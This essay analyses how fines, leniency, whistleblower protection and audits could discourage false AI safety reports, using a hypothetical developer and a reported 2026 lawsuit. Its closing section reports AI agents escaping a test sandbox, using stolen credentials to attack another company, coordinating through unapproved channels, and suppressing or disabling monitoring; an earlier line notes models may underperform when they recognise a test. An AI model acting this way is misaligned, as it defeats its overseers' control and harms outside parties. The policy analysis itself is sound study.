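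Article 99, which has applied since August 2025, covers misleading replies to national authorities. The amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu sets a company's maximum fine at 1 percent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. For most companies, the higher figure applies.

Self-reporting is a factor in setting fines under Article 99, but it isn't listed as one under Article 101. National authorities applying Article 99 also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, how far it cooperated, and what it gained. Under Article 101, the Commission must find intent or negligence before it can impose any fine, but it sets the amount based only on the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, along with proportionality.

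A company that corrects early could still benefit in two ways. Its false answer would have stood for less time, perhaps a day instead of five months. The Commission must also take account of commitments in codes of practice, so a signatory that updated its Model Report on time could ask for credit. On April 11, Wexcombe cannot put a figure on either benefit.

Delay is also risky for a developer in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, this period starts only when the conduct ends. Each request for information restarts it, up to a limit of ten years (longer if a court case suspends the period). The Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incorrect or misleading information.

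### The nuclear regulator's calculation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives companies credit for honesty in its formula for setting penalties. In the 1990s, an NRC team reviewing the agency's enforcement program found that it sometimes sent companies mixed messages. The NRC responded with a simpler calculation that put more weight on finding problems early and fixing them promptly.

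The staff first classify the violation by severity, which determines a base penalty. Deliberate misconduct can move a violation into a higher class. They then normally ask up to three questions:

1. Has the company had another serious enforcement action in roughly the past two years? If it hasn't, and the violation was neither deliberate nor in the two most severe classes, they skip the next question.
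2. Does the company deserve credit for identifying the problem?
3. Does it deserve credit for fixing the problem promptly and thoroughly?

A company that earns both credits pays nothing, a company that earns one pays the base penalty, and a company that earns neither pays double the base penalty. When the second question doesn't apply, a company pays nothing if it fixed the problem and the base penalty if it didn't. NRC staff can depart from these results in unusual cases. The NRC's February 2026 notice of its revised policy lists no change to the credits.

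Suppose the base penalty is $200,000 and Wexcombe had a serious violation last year. If its own engineer finds the firewall fault and the company fixes everything promptly, it pays nothing. If an outsider finds the fault and Wexcombe then fixes it properly, it pays $200,000. If an outsider finds it and Wexcombe responds badly, it pays $400,000.

These are modest sums for a company that runs reactors, and the agency doesn't impose them often. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 serious enforcement actions in 2025. That total includes actions against individuals, and not all such enforcement actions involve a fine. The scheme probably works mainly because the NRC keeps resident inspectors at power plants and can suspend a license. An AI regulator that copied the formula without those powers would have a much weaker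 scheme.

The NRC can also increase a penalty the longer a violation lasts. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Clarifying Civil Penalty Process* (2011) reported that the agency could treat each day as a separate violation if the company knew about the problem or had a clear chance to find and correct it, though the agency rarely did so. The daily maximum is $372,240, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). If Wexcombe ran a reactor and concealed the fault for the 151 days from April 10 to September 8, the maximum penalty would be about $56 million.

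### What a confession should cost

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the standard theory of fines for people who report themselves in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If the authorities catch a violator with probability p and impose a fine of s, a violator who stays silent pays p times s on average. If p is 0.2 and s is $1 million, that is $200,000. Kaplow and Shavell proposed fining violators this average amount, or slightly less, if they confess.

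A violator who can confess and pay $200,000, instead of facing a one-in-five chance of paying $1 million, has a reason to confess. The expected payment is the same, and anyone who dislikes risk will prefer the certain one. Breaking the law is no more attractive than before, because it costs about $200,000 on average either way. The authorities also save the money they would have spent finding violators who now identify themselves. Robert Innes added in 1999 that violators who come forward can repair the damage sooner.

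This reasoning fits a company that lied. If Wexcombe could knowingly publish a false number and later confess without a penalty, its expected penalty for lying would fall, so it should pay something even when it confesses.

The rule fits an honest mistake much less well. Kaplow and Shavell assume a violator who decides whether to break the law and knows afterwards that they did. Wexcombe made no such decision on March 3, so a fine set high enough to deter lying would have no lie to deter, though a smaller one might still encourage care. Its deliberate choice comes on April 10, when it can correct the error or hide it, and the main penalty should be for hiding it.

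The basic version of the theory also leaves out what a company loses besides the fine. If Wexcombe admits that its model can break into networks, it may lose customers, have to delay its next launch or have to pay for new safeguards. It faces these consequences whether Wexcombe or a researcher reveals what the model can do.

### A rule for honest errors

Let C be the amount a developer loses, apart from any fine, once people know about an error in its report. If the developer corrects the error itself, it loses C and pays a fine of D. If it conceals the error, there is a probability p that somebody exposes it, in which case the developer loses C and pays a fine of F.

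Correcting costs D + C for certain. Concealing costs F + C if somebody exposes the error and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is p(F + C). A developer that cares only about money will correct the error when:

D + C ≤ p(F + C)

Solving for F gives the smallest fine for concealment that makes correction worthwhile:

F ≥ (D + C)/p − C

If C is $10 million, p is 20 percent, and a developer that voluntarily corrects an error pays no fine, F must be at least $10 million/0.2 − $10 million, or $40 million. With a smaller fine, the developer does better on average by concealing the error.

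If the penalty F can't exceed California's maximum of $1 million, correction is worthwhile for this developer only if $10 million ≤ p × $11 million. The probability of exposure, p, must therefore be at least 10/11, or about 91 percent.

If C is zero, the formula reduces to D ≤ pF, which is Kaplow and Shavell's rule. Losses from disclosure make it much harder for regulators to encourage honest correction.

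These numbers are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured C or p for AI developers. The next table gives the smallest F that makes correction worthwhile for a range of values, assuming an honest correction brings no fine.

| Loss once the error is known | 10% chance of exposure | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9 million | $4 million | $1 million | $0.1 million |
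| $10 million | $90 million | $40 million | $10 million | $1.1 million |
| $100 million | $900 million | $400 million | $100 million | $11 million |

Raising the chance of exposure from 20 to 50 percent cuts the necessary fine by three quarters. A legislature that can't agree on large fines could spend money on finding errors instead.

The same formula can be applied to real maximum penalties. If C is $10 million and there is no fine for correcting, these are the lowest chances of exposure at which each maximum would make correction worthwhile.

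| Maximum fine for concealment | Lowest chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | 91% |
| One false statement, first violation in all three states: $3 million | 77% |
| California's earlier proposal: $10 million | 50% |
| Three false statements in all three states, highest count: $17 million | 37% |
| New York's original maximum for a later violation: $30 million | 25% |
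| EU, for a developer with turnover of $20 billion: $600 million | 1.6% |

The EU figure is the most impressive but the least realistic, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, $60 million, correction would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were at least 14 percent. If admitting the error meant withdrawing a flagship model at a cost of $1 billion, even the full $600 million would make correction worthwhile only if the chance of exposure exceeded about 63 percent.

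The state penalties look more adequate for reports that never become public. If Wexcombe corrects a confidential quarterly summary, it may lose only $100,000 in staff time and difficult meetings. With a 20 percent chance of exposure, a $400,000 fine for concealment would be enough to make correction worthwhile, and that is well below California's cap. But outsiders can't check a confidential summary, so the chance of exposure may be lower. At 5 percent, the fine would have to be $1.9 million.

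### Why the discount has to be deep

The figures in both tables depend on letting honest developers correct errors without a penalty, which none of the AI laws guarantees. Suppose Wexcombe was careless in March and expects the same $1 million penalty whether it corrects the card or somebody exposes the error. It then loses $11 million if it corrects the card, and the same amount if it conceals the error and somebody finds out. Wexcombe has no financial reason to correct the card unless exposure is certain. Raising the penalty for concealment to $600 million wouldn't help if the penalty for correcting rose to the same amount.

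Partial discounts can also be too small. If the Commission halved a $600 million fine for a developer that came forward, and the developer lost $10 million through disclosure, correction would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were at least 51 percent. At a 20 percent chance, the discount must be more than 80 percent, however large the fine. The Justice Department's discount of 50 to 75 percent for companies that narrowly miss its best terms would be too small in that case.

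The department's policy may still work. When a company discovers a serious crime, several employees usually know about it, so managers may put the chance of exposure well above 20 percent. They may also fear a trial more than the fine. But the calculation suggests that an AI regulator would get more corrections by waiving the penalty for honest errors than by reducing it.

The discount also has to shrink with time. If Wexcombe can correct the card without penalty any time before exposure, it may wait for a warning, such as a reporter's call or a letter from the regulator. Suppose it would get a warning in time in half of all cases that lead to exposure. It would then face the fine for concealment only in the other half, so the minimum fine would double from $40 million to $80 million. Ending penalty-free corrections once the regulator asks a question or exposure is imminent would lower the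 minimum again.

### Losses that no regulator imposes

So far C has been the same whether Wexcombe or an outsider reveals the truth, but customers may well punish concealment more harshly. If disclosure by Wexcombe would cost it $10 million but exposure after a cover-up would cost $50 million, the expected cost of staying silent is 20 percent of $50 million, or $10 million. Wexcombe then has enough reason to correct the card without any fine.

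In some fields these losses are very large. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, examined American companies that regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. It estimated that the damage to the companies' reputations was over 7.5 times the sum of all the legal penalties. Investors who discover that a company's accounts are false have reason to demand better terms.

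Reputation matters less when the victims aren't customers or investors. For example, people living near a polluting factory often don't buy its products. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies that had broken environmental laws lost market value about equal to their legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation.

AI developers probably fall somewhere between the two. A bank that runs Wexcombe's model on its own network would care a great deal about a hidden hacking result, but most chatbot users wouldn't, and the people hurt by a catastrophic misuse might never have been customers. For a developer that sells mainly to cautious businesses and governments, the threat of reputational damage may provide much of the deterrence that a fine would, but it would be unwise to count on this for every developer.

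F should also include some legal consequences other than fines. For Cruise, losing its driverless permits mattered far more than the roughly $2.1 million it paid in penalties. The EU can restrict or recall a model, which could cost a developer more than 3 percent of its turnover. The American AI laws give the states no comparable power over a developer that misleads them.

### The people who decide

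The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker, although employees decide whether to correct a report and shareholders pay most of the fine. Suppose Wexcombe's head of safety would lose a $2 million bonus if the company corrected the card. A $40 million fine makes the correction worthwhile for Wexcombe, but the head of safety may still prefer a 20 percent chance of someone discovering the error to the certain loss of the bonus. The head of safety may also have left the company by the time anyone discovers the error.

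The penalty clauses in the state AI laws don't apply to employees. A board could partly make up for this by taking back bonuses from people who hid an error and protecting the pay of people who reported one. Criminal law can punish individuals, but only those who deceived on purpose. Joseph Sullivan's $50,000 fine probably worried Uber's other executives less than his risk of going to prison.

Leniency may have to reach individuals too. In a theoretical model of corporate crime, Angelucci and Han find that the authorities can deter more misconduct, without more frequent audits, by giving employees who confess a strictly lower penalty than they would expect if they stayed silent. This holds even though the lower penalty makes both confessing and offending more attractive. For employees who are indifferent to risk, a full amnesty is optimal in the model. Such an amnesty goes further than Kaplow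 and Shavell's discount, and depends on holding the employer liable as well.

An amnesty for individuals makes more sense for an engineer who kept quiet for two weeks because a manager asked for time than for a head of safety who personally ordered a false entry.

### Penalties that discourage looking

The rule for honest errors starts on April 10, after the engineer has found the fault. A company can avoid having to decide whether to correct a fault by not looking for any.

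Jennifer Arlen identified this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). When a company polices its employees, it deters some crimes but also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest, which can raise the company's expected penalty. If the added risk of detection outweighs the deterrence, a larger penalty can make the company police less.

The same can happen with safety tests. Suppose Wexcombe could recheck its published results for $20,000, with a 5 percent chance of finding a serious error. If it finds one and corrects it, it loses $10 million, so the expected cost of checking is $20,000 plus $500,000, or $520,000. If it doesn't check, an outsider has a 20 percent chance of finding the error if there is one. Even with a $1 million fine for carelessness added to the $10 million loss, the expected cost of not checking is only 0.05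 × 0.2 × $11 million, or $110,000.

Raising the fine for concealment doesn't change that comparison, because a company that never looks has nothing to conceal. It can even make matters worse, because Wexcombe may prefer not to look if the fine is very large. With a small fine, it might look, find an error and hide it, which would at least leave evidence that somebody might later leak.

To make the check worthwhile in this example, the fine for an error that Wexcombe carelessly failed to find would have to be about $42 million, slightly more than the fine for concealing one. Few legislatures would accept that, and it would be harsh on a company that made an ordinary mistake. Requiring the check would be better. Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1997 for combining penalties for wrongdoing with separate incentives for companies to monitor, investigate and report. In AI, that could mean requiring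 developers to recheck their main safety tests and fining them for skipping the check, even if it would have found nothing.

The gap is narrower in practice than the example suggests. Wexcombe has its own reasons to find out what its model can do, including avoiding a disaster that would cost far more than $10 million. If it finds the fault before release, it can fix the card without any public correction. Incentives are worst when it comes to rechecking old results that nobody outside the company has questioned.

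### Leniency and care before release

A rule that forgives honest corrections might also make developers less careful before they publish, depending mostly on how much they lose by issuing a correction.

Suppose the two-day check of the test network costs Wexcombe $20,000 and cuts the chance of a serious error from 10 percent to 2 percent, and that Wexcombe would eventually find and correct any error. If a correction costs $10 million in lost business, the check avoids $800,000 of that loss on average. Wexcombe should therefore do the check even if the regulator never fines anyone for a corrected mistake.

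A company has less reason to check its card before launch if correcting it later is cheap. Wexcombe might attract attention with an impressive card at launch and then correct it in June, when few people still read it. If the correction costs $100,000, the check saves only $8,000, so the company skips it. A $150,000 fine for careless errors would make the check worthwhile again, because it would raise the total cost of an error to $250,000, and 8 percent of that is $20,000.

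A small fine for carelessness therefore has a purpose even when the company corrects the error itself, but it makes correcting the error more expensive. At a 20 percent chance of exposure, each dollar added to the fine for companies that correct an error requires adding five dollars to the fine for those that conceal one. In this example, the fine for concealment would have to rise from $400,000 to $1.15 million, just above California's maximum for one violation.

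The small fine should apply only to carelessness. If a reasonable team would have missed the fault too, fining Wexcombe wouldn't make the next team more careful and would discourage that team from speaking up. Taking back what the company gained from the false report, as the EPA does with polluters, would also discourage developers from publishing first and checking later.

### When regulators get it wrong

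Another drawback of very large fines for concealment is that a regulator may mistakenly impose one on an honest company. Polinsky and Shavell treat such errors as one of the main complications in their survey of the theory of law enforcement.

An honest correction can look suspicious. Wexcombe's engineer finds the fault on April 10, but the evaluator's message from February suggests that somebody knew earlier. Suppose a regulator wrongly treats 5 percent of honest corrections as concealment and imposes the full fine. Because correcting now also carries a risk of being fined, the minimum fine needed to make it worthwhile rises from $40 million to about $53 million. If the regulator made this mistake in 20 percent of cases, the same rate at which outsiders expose hidden errors, no fine would be large enough, because raising it would increase the expected penalty for correcting as much as for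 concealing.

Accurate findings about what a company knew are therefore as important as the size of the fine. The dated records that help a regulator punish concealment also protect a developer that corrected its report as soon as it learned the truth. A regulator could require proof that the company knew its report was wrong before imposing the larger fine, and impose the smaller fine when the company was merely careless.

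### Penalties by intent and timing

The nuclear scheme and the economic models together suggest that the penalty should depend on both the developer's state of mind and when it comes forward. A developer that corrects an honest error should pay little or nothing. One that confesses to a known falsehood should pay something, though less than Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies when disclosure is itself expensive. If the full penalty were $100 million and the chance of exposure 20 percent, their formula would give $20 million. A company that would also lose $10 million once the falsehood became public, whether through confession or exposure, would confess only if the penalty for confessing were $12 million or less.

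The following table is an inference from these sources and does not describe any existing law. The first two penalty columns assume the developer corrects the report promptly after discovering the error. The last column covers both lies and innocent errors that the developer discovered and then hid. "Full penalty" means the fine for concealment, which the regulator would set with the formula and could increase for each day of silence.

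| When the truth comes out | Reasonable error | Careless error | Known falsehood or hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer corrects it before the regulator relies on it or asks about it | None | Any gain, plus a small fine | Any gain, plus somewhat less than p times the full penalty |
| Developer corrects it after reliance but before any question | None, if it helps to undo the decision | Any gain, plus a moderate fine | Any gain, plus a larger share of the full penalty |
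| Developer corrects it after the regulator asks | None, if it had only just found the error | Any gain, plus a larger fine | Any gain, plus most of the full penalty |
| An outsider exposes it | None, if it had made the required checks | Any gain, plus a fine large enough to make checking worthwhile | Any gain, plus the full penalty, with possible prosecution of the people responsible |

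## How false reports come to light

A promise of leniency encourages a company to correct its error only if the company expects somebody else to find it. The earlier calculations assumed a chance of exposure, which depends mostly on employees, auditors and outside researchers. Each may be unlikely to catch a given error, but the chance that at least one of them will is higher. If an employee had a 10 percent chance of exposing Wexcombe's broken hacking test, an auditor 15 percent and a researcher 20 percent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8), or about 39 percent. That assumes the three are independent, which is optimistic, because a company's poor records would make errors harder for all of them to find.

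Outside researchers can check only the models and documents they have access to. One was able to repeat the hacking test in September because Wexcombe sold access to the model. Nobody outside could have repeated a test of a model that Wexcombe used only in-house, or checked a confidential quarterly summary. Even a researcher who proves that a number is false rarely knows whether the company knew it was false. Solving either problem requires someone with inside access.

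### Employees

California's general labor law already barred employers from retaliating against employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 created new violations, so employees can now also safely report misleading statements about a framework, failure to follow it, unreported critical safety incidents and missing transparency reports, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A Wexcombe employee who knows that the card lists a test nobody ran could tell the attorney general, and could sue if Wexcombe fired them for it.

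SB 53 gives extra protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. The Institute thinks most safety staff probably qualify, though a court could limit the term to a much smaller team. It also notes that a danger to 49 people would apparently be too small to report this way, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person.

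The engineer who finds the firewall fault on April 10 may not be able to tell whether there was a violation of SB 53. Publishing the false zero violated the law only if it was dishonest or unreasonable, and the engineer may not know how the team approved the card. The law protects anyone with "reasonable cause to believe" that there was a violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. An engineer who had seen the evaluator's warning from February would probably meet that standard, but one who knew only about the firewall might not.

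The engineer could use the company's anonymous internal channel, which requires only good faith. But the Institute notes that the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, so an employee could use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

Contractors are the most important group that SB 53 leaves out. A California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the bill's amendments. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their safeguards and run their evaluations, so these people are well placed to spot a false report. The outside firm that got through Wexcombe's safeguards in an afternoon would know that the card was misleading, because it left out the firm's result. SB 53 wouldn't stop Wexcombe from cancelling the firm's contract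 if it complained.

SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who go to a journalist, even in an emergency. It protects covered employees who go to a "federal authority", but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the term may not include members of Congress.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Lawsuits are a more serious threat. Covered employees can sue for an injunction and attorney's fees, according to Wilson Sonsini, and the burden of proof can shift to the employer.

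New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so employees there must rely on the state's general law. The Illinois act largely follows California's but seems to contain a drafting mistake. The Illinois General Assembly's text exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers duties under other laws. Other exemptions may apply, but the mistake could matter to an employee deciding whether to come forward.

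### Executives' signatures

Executives can avoid learning about an error by not asking, but one who must sign for a report's accuracy has a reason to ask. SB 1047, a California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, originally required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, but it has to be willful. The start-up investor Y Combinator therefore exaggerated when it argued that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Its worry had some basis, though, because California law treats an unqualified statement that the signer doesn't know to be true like a known falsehood. In August 2024, legislators replaced certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement backed by civil penalties.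 SB 53 and the Illinois act don't require an executive to certify a report.

The best-known precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of a public company must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud involving managers. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so willfully.

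Convictions are hard to get. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

Executives commonly ask their subordinates to sign similar statements before signing their own, which may be the rule's main benefit. If Wexcombe's head of safety had done this on March 2, the evaluator who doubted the zero would have had to sign anyway, refuse, or write down the doubt. Each would have left a record, and a refusal would have been hard to ignore.

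A signature covers only what the signer knows when signing. An honest executive could have certified the figure of zero on March 3, and nothing would have prompted them to check it again in April. A certificate signed with each quarterly summary of internal risk, and also covering the published reports, would have prompted another check by the summer. Requiring the signature to be under penalty of perjury would also make it clearly a state crime to lie in a filing that only Cal OES sees.

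### Test logs and old drafts

Developers must keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, so an investigator can check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. The duty doesn't cover test logs, drafts or internal messages, which a developer can generally delete on its usual schedule as long as it isn't trying to obstruct an investigation.

Suppose Wexcombe had kept everything. An investigator could then reconstruct most of the story.

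| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Network log of the test | The firewall blocked every connection, so the zero measured nothing |
| Edit history of the test settings | Who configured the firewall, and whether anyone changed it later |
| Evaluator's message in February | Somebody doubted the result before publication, and who received the warning |
| Drafts and approvals of the card | Who wrote "very low", who approved it, and which results they had seen |
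| Engineer's report on April 10 | When an employee first knew the cause |
| Messages between April 10 and June 15 | Who else learned of the fault, and who decided to say nothing |

The network log alone would prove the error, but proving concealment would also take messages and approvals, like the chats that let Cruise's lawyers reconstruct October 3 almost minute by minute. Even then, a log can show that a message arrived but not that anyone understood it, and people who want to hide something can talk in person.

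Companies can also alter their logs. A fairly easy precaution would be for the developer to send the regulator a cryptographic hash of its test records when it publishes a card. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone changes the file, so it would reveal later tampering without revealing the contents. It wouldn't help if the records were false from the start.

### Illinois's auditors

California has no equivalent to the yearly audits that begin in Illinois in 2028. According to the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 removed audits that would have started in 2030.

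In the audit report, an Illinois auditor must explain any material deviations from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the methods and information behind the findings. The lead auditor must sign the report.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying. This protects trade secrets but could leave the auditor with little evidence of what it saw. By contrast, auditors of American public companies must keep their working papers for seven years.

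The auditor's findings might not reach the state in full. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the same version to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, though the developer must keep it until five years after it stops deploying the model. The attorney general could presumably subpoena the full report, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem. A developer can redact information to protect public safety, and could plausibly cite that reason to remove the paragraph about a model's hacking ability.

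### What different audits could catch

The Illinois act doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lowest level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, while at the highest they look for deliberate deception. The table applies the levels to Wexcombe's errors.

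| Level | Length and access | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with access to the model and some internal information | The false zero, if the auditor ran its own hacking test | A laboratory skill that appears only after many attempts with a search tool |
| AAL-2 | Months, with samples of test logs and staff interviews | The firewall fault, if the auditor reproduced that test, and the outside firm's omitted result | Faults in tests that the auditor didn't sample, or a long cover-up |
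| AAL-3 | Years, with access to any system or decision and to safety-related messages | The engineer's report on April 10 and the later silence | Collusion between several parties, or sabotage of the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Logs that someone had altered to hide the fault | Completely new methods of evasion |

Sampling is a serious weakness at AAL-2. If Wexcombe's card reported 40 tests and the auditor reproduced five at random, the auditor would have a one in eight chance of including the hacking test. A good auditor would do better by starting with the tests that matter most to the conclusions. Even a reviewer with limited access can find mistakes, as METR did when it caught the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

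The paper, published in January 2026, recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. The paper's very rough estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue. The largest developers could afford the two higher levels, at several million dollars a year, but the paper judged that neither was feasible yet.

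According to the paper, even a careful audit of a company's flagship product may miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. An auditor who tested only Wexcombe's chat app would find that its biological filter worked, and might never learn that business customers had no filter.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Access doesn't help much if the auditor has a reason not to report what it finds. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year randomized trial of 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

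Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

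The researchers left about half of the plants in this system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
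- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants that had stayed in it. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a type of air pollution, but the back-checks put the figure at 59 percent. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), while the back-checks found 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

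Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. However, auditors still reported too many plants as just below the particulate limit.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within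 the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, which gave the others little reason to clean up.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't isolate the effect of each one. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The trial also ran for only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Because of the trial, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice in the assignments.

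### What AI regulators could copy

In Illinois, the company selects and pays its own auditor, which was also the main weakness of Gujarat's old audit system. Banning payments that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to lie, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois also lacks Gujarat's three-year limit.

A state could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, so it has a way to collect the money. The legislature would still have to change the rule that developers hire their own auditors. For audits at AAL-3, *Frontier AI Auditing* would require payment from a source other than the developer.

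Back-checks would probably carry over best. A second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests, and the state could stop using auditors whose results the second team couldn't reproduce. The second team would need its own equipment, because if it reran the hacking test on Wexcombe's practice network before anyone fixed the firewall, it would also get zero.

Comparing the two teams' results would be harder than in Gujarat, where auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same standard methods. Two honest teams can get very different scores from the same AI model if one allows more attempts or writes better prompts. A bonus for matching the back-check could therefore penalize a team for finding more, unless the regulator set the prompts and the number of attempts in advance. Cheating is possible in both settings, since a plant can turn down its boiler on the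 day of a scheduled visit and an AI model may underperform when it recognizes a test.

Randomly assigning auditors would also be difficult because there are few frontier developers and few teams able to audit them, whereas the trial had hundreds of plants and at least 34 audit firms each year. An AI auditor might need months to learn a developer's systems, and changing auditors every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases.

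Better audits may not make developers more careful unless the penalties are serious. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10 percent of the plants at least once, so the dirtiest plants had good reason to fear a shutoff if an auditor reported honestly. If an honest auditor exposed the false zero in Wexcombe's card, the state AI laws would allow a fine of at most a few million dollars, and Wexcombe could keep selling the model.

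## When a disclosure is used against the company that made it

Developers themselves revealed much of what the public knows about AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026. OpenAI announced in July that its agents had hacked another company, and Anthropic followed with several reports about its own models. In November, California and a group of nonprofits filed separate lawsuits that use such disclosures as evidence. These lawsuits may affect whether developers report future incidents.

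### California's case against OpenAI

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it didn't learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

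In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI described an "unprecedented cyber incident" in which its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In August, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and acknowledged that capable agents could now get around technical controls and work together through unapproved channels.

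On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. No court has ruled on the allegations that follow.

The state accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about how it tested its models. OpenAI had told them that it monitored the models robustly and that its sandboxes (sealed computing environments) could stop a model from breaking out and doing real damage. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments and failed to follow its own internal policies.

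Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI.

| What OpenAI disclosed | To whom | What California uses it to argue |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | The public, in July and August | OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards |
| More than 80 losses of control during testing | The Attorney General's office | The attack was not an isolated event |
| Agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | The public, in early October | OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive |
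| More capable models are harder to supervise | The public, about a month later | The same |

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 incidents are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta blurred the difference by calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Some of the others may have been minor.

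California also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is right, OpenAI supplied a total but not the list needed to check it.

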